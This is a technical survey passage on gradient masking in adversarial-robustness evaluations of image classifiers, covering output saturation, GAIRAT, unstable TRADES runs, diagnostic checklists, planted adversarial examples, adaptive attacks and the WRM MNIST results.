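Single precision rounds a number to 1 if it is less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1. With a factor of 10, the true label's probability is 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so it rounds to 1 and the label's weight in the gradient becomes 0. The attack's steps still follow the gradient of the second label's score, but they no longer depend on the true label's score. With a factor of 100, the other labels' probabilities are also too small to store, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not change the input. Neither factor affects DLR.

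Croce and Hein showed this effect in the Atzmon network, whose accuracy under Auto-PGD was almost twice as high with the cross-entropy loss as with the DLR loss. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradients and made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studies these rounding errors in targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds. Yu proposes a version of cross-entropy that rescales the scores by a factor chosen to minimise the error. In attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, it outperformed plain cross-entropy, DLR and the C&W loss.

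Networks can saturate without any defence. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task so easy that their confidence often reaches exactly 1. One image received scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong label's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number that single precision stores at full accuracy, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The computed probability was 0, so the gradient was also 0. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a wrong-label probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was enough for a non-zero gradient.

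One of these classifiers was a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. The gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test bubbles. A second ResNet-20 was trained on ambiguous marks as well. The table lists both networks' accuracy under Auto-PGD.

| L∞ budget | Clear marks only, cross-entropy | Clear marks only, DLR | With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | With ambiguous marks, DLR |
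|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The second network had no robustness even at 4/255, yet its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose with the budget to almost 65%. A masked score can also be roughly right, as it was for the first network, which kept 100% accuracy at 4/255 under both losses. But the cross-entropy result was not evidence of robustness, because that attack would have left accuracy at 100% whether or not there were misclassified inputs nearby.

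DLR's denominator requires a third-highest score, which does not exist with only two labels, so the study dropped the denominator and used the difference between the two scores. This difference changes when the scores are rescaled, but it contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident.

### Reweighting training images: GAIRAT

Gradients can also mislead an attack without being close to zero. This seems to have happened with GAIRAT, the method that *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced. Its starting point is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all adversarial images, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT runs K steps of PGD on each image, counts the number κ for which the image is still classified correctly, and multiplies the image's loss by

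w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

With λ = 0, an image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1. An image that it first gets wrong halfway through the attack steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that it still gets right after all the steps has a weight of about 0.00005, roughly 22,000 times smaller than the first.

The method appeared to work well. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 7.03 points higher than PGD-AT's at the end of training and 5.85 points higher at the best checkpoint. Five training runs gave similar results. The gains fell to 4.24 and 4.33 points under PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

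Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and multiplied the network's scores by 10 inside the attack. The adversarial images they found also fool the original network, because rescaling does not change its predictions. The table compares their results with the accuracies first reported for the end of training.

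| Attack | PGD-AT | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD+ | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD, scores × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD+, scores × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than PGD-AT under the strongest attack on each network. Running PGD for longer would not have revealed this, since 200 steps with a small step size barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

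Attacking GAIRAT effectively required scaling its scores up, whereas for saturated networks they must be scaled down. Hitaj and colleagues argue that scaling up strengthens the gradient. However, the gradient's size does not affect PGD under L∞, so a change in its direction is a more likely explanation. Cross-entropy pushes an image towards each wrong label in proportion to that label's probability. Suppose the true label scores 1.0, the best wrong label 0.8 and eight others 0.4 each. The best wrong label receives only 16% of the push, and the rest goes to labels that are harder to reach. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises its share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on the wrong label that is easiest to reach.

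This explanation fits the results in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022), which measured logit margins on the training images. An image's logit margin is the true label's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong labels. PGD-AT produced one group of images with small margins and another with large ones, while GAIRAT and similar methods produced a single group with margins near zero. Reweighting had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

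Kanai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on several methods that treat training images unequally. They trained each network three times. MAIL weights each image by the difference between the predicted probabilities of the true label and the most probable wrong label, while EWAT gives more weight to images with more uncertain predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
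|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| EWAT | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |

GAIRAT's apparent gain became a loss of 10 points on both CIFAR-10 networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) traces the loss to three of AutoAttack's four attacks. GAIRAT was much weaker against these three but held up against the fourth, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

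The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method withstands some attacks better than others, and argues that training against one attack can't be expected to defend against all of them. That argument would be fair if the other attacks had used a different norm or a larger budget, but AutoAttack searched the same L∞ ball. PGD-AT also trains only on PGD examples, and its accuracy did not collapse in the same way.

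### Does the problem extend to distributionally robust weights?

WRM, UDR and Wasserstein fine-tuning do not weight the losses of different images unequally, so GAIRAT's failure says little about them. It is more relevant to methods whose adversary reweights the data. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, combine ordinary pointwise attacks with weights from distributionally robust optimisation. Their adversary chooses the weights that most increase the total loss, minus r times the KL divergence from equal weights. The solution is

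w_i proportional to exp(ℓ_i / r)

where ℓ_i is the loss on the adversarial version of image i. ARMOR's weights have the same exponential form. The smaller r is, the more unequal the weights become.

The risk can be roughly estimated from Kanai and colleagues' analysis of a simplified problem where training moves the scores directly. In that problem, the logit margin under weighted cross-entropy eventually grows like the logarithm of the product of weight and training time. Dividing an image's weight by 22,000, as GAIRAT can, therefore lowers its margin by about 10. With exponential weights and r = 1, two images whose losses differ by 2 have weights that differ by a factor of 7.4, so the easier image's margin is lowered by about 2. If r = 0.2, the factor is again 22,000 and the margin is lowered by about 10.

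Sow and colleagues' weights should also recover sooner when an easy image's margin shrinks, because the image's loss rises and its weight starts to increase immediately. GAIRAT leaves the weight near zero until PGD can fool the image within K steps. Distributionally robust weights with a moderate r are therefore less likely than GAIRAT's to cause masking, though a small r could bring the problem back.

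Sow and colleagues report a gain of 3.5 points under PGD on CIFAR-10, mostly on the most vulnerable images. This does not rule out gradient masking, because GAIRAT had a larger gain under PGD that became a loss under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on networks trained with several values of r would test for it directly.

Emphasising difficult images does not always cause masking, however. EWAT roughly matched PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues' own method, which switches to a different loss on the difficult images instead of giving them more weight, scored 49.4% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 1.4 points above PGD-AT. ARoW, which regularises less robust images more strongly, performed consistently across all four AutoAttack components.

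### TRADES runs that overstate robustness

Masking can also appear in some runs of an established method and not in others. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES, changing only the random seed. These are two of their CIFAR-100 networks, both trained with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1:

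| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack accounts for most of the difference.

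Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten CIFAR-100 networks for each combination of β and batch size, and counted the unstable ones:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

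The learning rate also affected stability. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. Lowering the rate during training did not prevent the problem at β = 1, where accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

The likely cause is the KL term in TRADES. The training attack alters images to push the network's predictions on them away from its predictions on the clean images, and the weight updates pull the two back together. Training can reduce this term by making the network robust, or by making its loss surface so rugged that the attack can't find a damaging change. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined closely, the KL term's gradient spiked at epoch 102 while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed steady.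 In some epochs the network even classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones.

Some networks recovered from masking by themselves after a difficult batch caused a large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to ten batches whenever a check during training suggested masking. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. Adversarial weight perturbation did not solve the problem.

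UDR's version of TRADES keeps the KL term, so it could fail in the same way. If the ordinary TRADES baseline were unstable and masked its gradients, UDR would look worse than it should under PGD and better than it should under AutoAttack. The risk is greatest on CIFAR-100 with a small β, where a single run of each method could produce a 10-point difference unrelated to distributional robustness.

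## Tests for gradient masking

An evaluator can detect many cases of gradient masking by looking for results that a working attack could not produce. For example, a white-box attack should succeed on at least as many images as an attack with less information. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. They are worth running on both the baselines and the distributionally robust network, since masking in either distorts the comparison.

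### Comparing gradients with finite differences

Before running any attack, the evaluator can compare the computed gradient g with measured changes in the loss. For an image x, a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, the two sides of this formula should nearly agree:

g · v ≈ ( ℓ(x + ηv) − ℓ(x − ηv) ) / 2η

A large mismatch, or a gradient of exactly zero, suggests rounding, a component with no useful slope or an error in the code.

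This check works better in the direction of the gradient, where the slope should equal the gradient's length, than in random directions, where the slope is typically much smaller. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) used random directions to test a defence that passes ImageNet images through small trained filters before classifying them. The median gradient length was 1.67 and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which the paper takes as evidence against masking. But each image has 150,528 pixel values, so the slope in a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004. The mismatch was at least as large as the slope, and a gradient unrelated to the loss would have given much the same result.

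Even perfect agreement tells the evaluator only about the gradient very close to the image. At η = 0.01, a random step changes a typical pixel value by less than 0.01/255, while the attacks on this defence could change it by 4/255. The gradient can be correct at every point and still be useless over the larger distance. The evaluator should therefore also take one step of the size the attack uses, such as 2/255 per pixel value, and check whether the loss rises.

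### Changing the steps, the starts and the loss

Next, the evaluator runs single-step FGSM and PGD with the same perturbation budget. If accuracy is lower under FGSM, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss. But both attacks use the network's gradients, so they can fail together. If the gradients are all zero, neither attack changes the image and the comparison looks normal.

The convergence check described earlier, which adds steps and restarts, shows whether PGD has run long enough. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but mention a case that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts.

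Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, give one example where this check works and one where it fails. They studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With a compressor called CRDR, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.1% after 10 steps of PGD to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Their main comparison used 10 steps and gave 34.5%, so it greatly overstated robustness. With another compressor, Hyperprior, accuracy stayed flat because the attack had failed: it was 78.8% after 10 steps and 78.9% after 400, almost the same as on clean images.

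Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise left accuracy at 79.2%. The attack worked about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient contained no useful information. Training a second network to imitate the compressor and using its gradients on the backward pass reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

Changing the attack's loss is another check that takes little compute. The evaluator can run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, then repeat the cross-entropy attack with the scores multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. Switching between the two losses changed accuracy by only 0.5 points on the original PGD-AT network for CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on the TRADES network. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) reports a far larger difference on a network trained by defensive distillation, which saturates the outputs. Auto-PGD left that network with 99% accuracy using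 cross-entropy and 0% using DLR.

DLR can be a weaker attack loss than cross-entropy. Against a defence that also rejects suspicious images, DLR left 68% accuracy and cross-entropy left 3%. A small difference between the losses does not prove that either works. Against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, Auto-PGD left 35% accuracy with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR, but an attack that accounted for the defence's jagged loss left 9%.

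### Removing the limit on the perturbation

Accuracy under attack should fall as ε grows, and at ε = 0.5 it should be no better than guessing. A curve that levels off early is a warning sign of gradient masking. Hyperprior still had 77.8% accuracy at ε = 16/255 after 400 steps of PGD.

Passing this check is weak evidence against gradient masking, because a larger region usually contains more adversarial examples, and even a poor search may find one. An attack that succeeds on every image at 16/255 could still miss many errors at 4/255.

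The check can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attack failed on at least two images for every model, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because searching the entire pixel range is a different problem from searching within 8/255. For example, Xie and colleagues' 17 combined attacks found few errors that AutoAttack had missed on leading CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

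### Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among the clearest signs of masking, because it means the gradients are probably a poor guide for the white-box attack. The original PGD-AT network for CIFAR-10 did not show this sign, since Square Attack, which is black-box, was about eight points weaker than the white-box Auto-PGD. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks.

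Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box and black-box attacks image by image, since equal averages can hide errors that only the black-box attack finds. A black-box attack that does slightly better than a white-box attack is not conclusive evidence of masking. On MNIST, Square Attack was two points stronger than Auto-PGD against PGD-AT, which has no other known signs of masking. Black-box attacks can also fail because they may need more than 100,000 queries per image and do poorly on networks with random outputs.

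In a transfer attack, the evaluator creates adversarial images for a substitute network and tests them on the target. The substitute should be as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. An undefended version of the target or a PGD-AT network works well. Images that fool several substitutes at once transfer better. Räber and colleagues attacked the bare classifier behind Hyperprior, ignoring the compressor. The resulting images reduced the defended network's accuracy to 48.8%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 78.8%.

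A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Most claims for distributionally robust networks on CIFAR-10 are below that level.

Random search needs neither gradients nor a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points on each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original image and moving closer after each success. If this finds an error that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs to be fixed.

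Random search is so inefficient that it detects only severe failures. Suppose the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is linear and equally steep in all 3,072 pixel values. FGSM chooses the correct sign for every value, while about half the signs in a random pattern are wrong, so their effects mostly cancel. The best of 100,000 random patterns would raise the loss only about 8% as much as FGSM.

### Plotting the loss surface

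The evaluator can take a few images on which the attack failed and plot the loss over a grid of points near each one. Cliffs, plateaus and many small peaks suggest that gradients will mislead the search. Tramèr and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All by moving an input in a random direction and plotting the gap between the true label's score and the highest score of any wrong label. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped and then stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input, which explains why the model's gradients were of so little use.

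A smooth loss plot is weak evidence against gradient masking when it covers only a small part of the attacker's budget. Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss on a 41 × 41 grid along two random directions of length 1, going up to 3/255 each way. The loss varied by only about 0.00005. But an L2 distance of 3/255, spread over 150,528 pixel values, changes each value by about 0.008/255, roughly one five-hundredth of the 4/255 that the attacker could use. A more useful plot has the attack's direction on one axis and extends to the full budget on both.

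Comparing loss-surface plots on the same scale also helps. Räber and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the loss across each surface and found 0.05 for the bare classifier, compared with 0.33 and 0.32 for two versions of CRDR. They acknowledge some masking in CRDR but argue that it does not explain why the second version, which reconstructs images more realistically, is more robust than the first.

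### Why passing the checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues originally listed five signs of masking:

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks without a limit do not always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

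The five signs of gradient masking came with a caution that they might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to cite the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning on parametric noise injection (PNI). PNI adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, learns how much to add, and combines this with adversarial training. Its creators had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

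Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked both groups of networks with FGSM and with 10 steps of PGD, using five restarts. They then repeated the attacks on the noisy networks, averaging 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise. The table gives results at 4/255 for the default version of PNI.

| Attack | Without PNI | With PNI |
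|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| FGSM | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| PGD | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| PGD, averaged gradients | not needed | 44.50% |

The apparent gain of 9.7 points under PGD became a loss of 6.4 points. PGD was still a stronger attack than FGSM on the noisy network, so comparing single-step and iterated attacks did not reveal the masking. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, including six vision transformers, and every one was less robust than its noise-free baseline under PGD with averaged gradients.

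Popovic and colleagues took PNI's clean checklist from the original paper and did not repeat the five checks, which weakens their experiment. PNI is also random, unlike the networks that WRM and UDR produce, so the experiment does not show how often a deterministic network would pass the checks while masking its gradients. But this one counterexample does show that a network can pass them all and still mask its gradients. Failing a check does not prove that a defence is useless either, since Carlini and colleagues, who wrote a longer checklist, point out that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item on it.

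### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look inside the attack instead of comparing only its final accuracy. Their software monitors six indicators, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Approximate the faulty component on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average gradients over nearby points |
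| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Include every component in the attack |
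| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues examined four widely used attack libraries and found that the PGD code in all of them returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the network. This programming error, called silent success, affected a third of the test images on a defence that randomly transforms images.

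The indicators were tested on seven defences, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired for every original evaluation, while none fired for PGD attacks on an undefended network and a PGD-AT network. The original attacks left accuracy between 32% and 95%, and applying the remedies reduced it to between 0% and 9%. Auto-PGD would have broken four of the defences, but the better of its versions left accuracy at 12%, 28% and 51% on the other three.

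For ordinary networks such as those trained with WRM or UDR, the most relevant indicators are incomplete optimisation and unstable predictions. The unstable-predictions indicator uses such a small radius that it would miss an obstacle 2/255 away. Pintor and colleagues also stress that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

### Planting adversarial examples

If an attack finds nothing, the usual difficulty is that nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get round this by modifying the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

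1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and others exactly ε away from it.
2. Pass all of these points through the network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the inner points and one for the outer ones. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds a point with the outer label.

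Each outer point is an adversarial example by construction, so a perfect attack would succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95% to pass the test. They also rescale the new layer to match the range of the original scores, because masking can depend on that range.

Of 13 published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak, 11 failed the test. One had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack, but its attack found only 4% of the planted examples. A coding error had caused this by letting some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the attack found every planted example and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

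The other two evaluations passed although they were flawed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random sampling found them more than 75% of the time.

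The test therefore needs the right level of difficulty. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points makes the test harder by shrinking the region the attack must find. On one defence, this made PGD and Auto-PGD fail, while FAB still found every planted example. The ranking matched the attacks' results on the real defence, where accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB.

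Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. An attack's score means little unless it is well above that of random sampling with about the same number of queries. Letting evaluators choose the difficulty at which their own attack passes carries some risk, so they should report both the attack's score and the random-sampling score.

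Networks trained with WRM, UDR or Wasserstein fine-tuning normally end in a linear layer, so the test applies to them without changes. But it can miss the failure suspected in GAIRAT, because the modified network has only one wrong label for cross-entropy to push towards.

An evaluator could also adapt the test to attacks with a shared budget. If every image has a planted error no more than ε away, the worst-case accuracy under a shared budget of ε is 0%, so any accuracy that remains after the attack is due to the attack's weakness. Adapting the test is straightforward for WDA, which searches around each image separately, but W-PGD would have to combine gradients from a different modified network for each image.

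### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Tramèr and colleagues developed such attacks for 13 defences published at leading conferences. Most of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran an ordinary 400-step PGD attack on k-Winners-Take-All. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, an adversarially trained network with a claimed accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255 was only 0.16% accurate. PGD-AT is far more accurate without the defence, so adding the defence had undone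 the benefit of adversarial training.

Breaking some defences required a different attack, not just more computation. One defence detected adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how much the scores changed, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. PGD was easy to detect because it made the network unusually confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed each image's scores towards those of an ordinary image from another class. The simpler version of the defence then detected only 17% of the attacks, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

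They advise keeping the attack as simple as possible and checking that a higher loss means the attack is closer to success. Replacing cross-entropy with ReDLR in a shared-budget attack is an adaptation of this kind.

WRM and UDR add no component that an attacker could target, so an evaluator has fewer ways to adapt an attack to them. The evaluator can still choose the loss and its scale to suit the network, average gradients over nearby points, and start PGD from images that fooled a PGD-AT network. The evaluator should also use a different attack from the one used in training.

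### Automating the evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they examined. Recent work has automated parts of the process. Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026) screens networks before running computationally intensive attacks. One of its measures checks whether an attack has stopped at a point where the gradient offers no further improvement. Another estimates robustness from how well the network separates the classes internally, and is about 30 times faster.

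On CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, AUTO-ART was right about masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure does not measure how many masked networks it missed. Its fast estimate ranked networks similarly to AutoAttack, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. At 0.81, about one pair of networks in ten is in the wrong order, so the estimate is suitable for screening but not for detecting a gain of one or two points.

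Language-model agents may eventually take over the adaptive part. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which agents tried to break published defences. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as textbook-style exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. With a stronger language model, the rates were 54% and 21%. Agents have improved considerably since then, so these results probably understate what current agents can do.

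### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a new training method produces a CIFAR-10 network with these accuracies at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 60% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 59% |
| AutoAttack | 48% |
| Square Attack alone | 47% |

Going from 20 to 1,000 steps of PGD lowers accuracy by only one point, so running the attack for longer is unlikely to lower it much further. This result alone does not distinguish a robust network from one with misleading gradients.

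AutoAttack then lowers accuracy by another 11 points. The drop was only two to three points on nine of the leading networks that Xie and colleagues tested, so PGD, at least with this loss, works unusually badly on this network.

The most worrying result comes from Square Attack. Accuracy is 12 points lower under it than under PGD with 1,000 steps, so on at least 12% of the test images it must have succeeded where PGD failed. Square Attack is normally weaker than PGD on a sound CIFAR-10 network, so this is strong evidence of gradient masking.

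AutoAttack left accuracy one point higher than the separate Square Attack run, which could not happen on the same images with identical settings and random choices, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. The separate run may have used more queries, different random squares or different images. If each attack was run on its own sample of 1,000 images, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference could be due to chance. If both runs used the same images, the evaluator should count an image as fooled when either attack succeeded. For example, if AutoAttack fooled a further 2% of the test set beyond the images fooled in the separate Square Attack run, combined accuracy would fall from 47% to 45%.

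The next step is to look at AutoAttack's components separately. If Auto-PGD leaves 58% accuracy with cross-entropy but 49% with DLR, the problem is mainly the cross-entropy loss. Rescaling the scores should then make PGD much stronger, and the AutoAttack result may be close to the true value.

If both versions of Auto-PGD leave accuracy at about 58%, the gradients themselves are probably misleading, and most of the errors come from Square Attack. Robust accuracy could then be well below 47%. On the original PGD-AT and TRADES networks, accuracy was 9.1 and 6.4 points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. If Square Attack is equally weak here, a better attack would leave roughly 38% to 41%, though this is only a guess. The evaluator should try averaged gradients, transfer from a PGD-AT network and many more Square Attack queries, and use planted examples to check whether the improved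 attack works.

Until then, the evaluator can report only that robust accuracy on the images in the Square Attack run is at most 47%, which is no better than the 48.04% that Li and colleagues' ordinary PGD-AT ResNet-18 kept under AutoAttack. An evaluator who stopped at PGD would have reported 59%, about 11 points above that baseline.

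## The 2018 MNIST experiment and its certificate

The main evidence for WRM comes from its own paper, which Sinha and colleagues posted in October 2017, presented at ICLR in 2018 and last revised in May 2020. Packt Hub's summary of the conference reviews gives an average score of 9 out of 10, but also reports complaints that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that the paper lacked proper baselines. The paper reports both attacks on trained networks and a certificate. The attacks give only an upper bound on accuracy, while the certificate puts an upper bound on the damage any attacker could do.

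### The network, the rivals and the attacks

Sinha and colleagues began with a small synthetic problem, classifying points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. About 70% of the points were inside, so a robust network should push its boundary outwards to give the larger class more room. Training with WRM pushed the boundary further out than plain training or training on FGSM examples. The boundary was symmetrical with ELUs, for which the penalty guaranteed a reliable inner search, but lopsided with ReLUs, which have no such guarantee.

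The MNIST network had three convolutional layers with ELUs, then one fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues set the penalty γ to 0.04 times the images' average L2 norm of 9.21, or about 0.37. With this penalty, the adversary moves an image by an L2 distance d only if the move raises the loss by at least 0.37d². The cross-entropy at the decision boundary can be as low as 0.69, so the adversary moves an image with a loss near zero to such a point only if the distance is at most about 1.37. This is a moderate perturbation, equal to 15% of the average norm.

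The experiment compared WRM with plain training and with adversarial training on examples from FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD. These three adversarial methods used the L2 norm in training, with ε equal to WRM's root mean square distance. Every iterative method used 15 steps, both in training and in the attacks. WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as plain training, about as long as the other adversarial methods took.

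All five networks had at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. The adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the plain one under PGD attacks in both L2 and L∞, and WRM made the fewest. The pattern was the same under FGSM and iterated FGSM attacks. The paper plots error against attack budget but doesn't include a table of values. The L2 comparison is fairer because none of the networks had trained against L∞ attacks.

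### Where the advantage ends

WRM's lead shrank when Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty to about 0.18 and enlarged the other methods' budgets to match. At the lower penalty, the concavity condition failed for more than 10% of the training images instead of 2%, so gradient ascent was less likely to find the worst perturbation. In a separate experiment, they used the same adversary to attack WRM networks trained at several penalties. Lowering the training penalty improved robustness by less and less, which is consistent with gradient ascent becoming less reliable.

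Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with methods trained in L∞. All the methods performed about equally well with small training budgets. With large ones, WRM had higher clean accuracy and made fewer errors under small attacks in either norm, but it made more errors under large attacks, especially in L∞. A version of WRM with a squared L∞ cost showed similar trends.

They argue that large L∞ attacks are a poor test because they can make an image unreadable. This objection is good at a budget of 0.5 but weaker at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Robustness to L∞ attacks also may not extend to other kinds of change. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) lists several weaknesses of the PGD-AT network for MNIST, including vulnerability to randomly flipping five pixels. Such a change has an L2 norm of at most √5, or about 2.2.

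### Do small gradients explain the robustness?

Sinha and colleagues attribute WRM's performance to smaller gradients near the original images. They cite the fixed-penalty attack mentioned earlier, in which the average squared distances differed by orders of magnitude between networks and were smallest on the WRM network.

The training objective does favour small gradients. If the loss is nearly linear around an image and its gradient has length g, moving the image by d changes the penalised loss by gd − γd². The best distance is g/(2γ), and the gain there is g²/(4γ). WRM therefore minimises approximately

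clean loss + (average of g²) / (4γ)

At γ = 0.37, the coefficient of the average squared gradient is about 0.68. The squared distance an image moves is g²/(4γ²), where g is the gradient length, so a hundredfold difference in squared distance requires only a tenfold difference in g.

Small gradients make a network robust if they stay small for some distance. If the loss curves upwards by at most L in every direction, then at distance d it is at most

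ℓ + gd + Ld²/2

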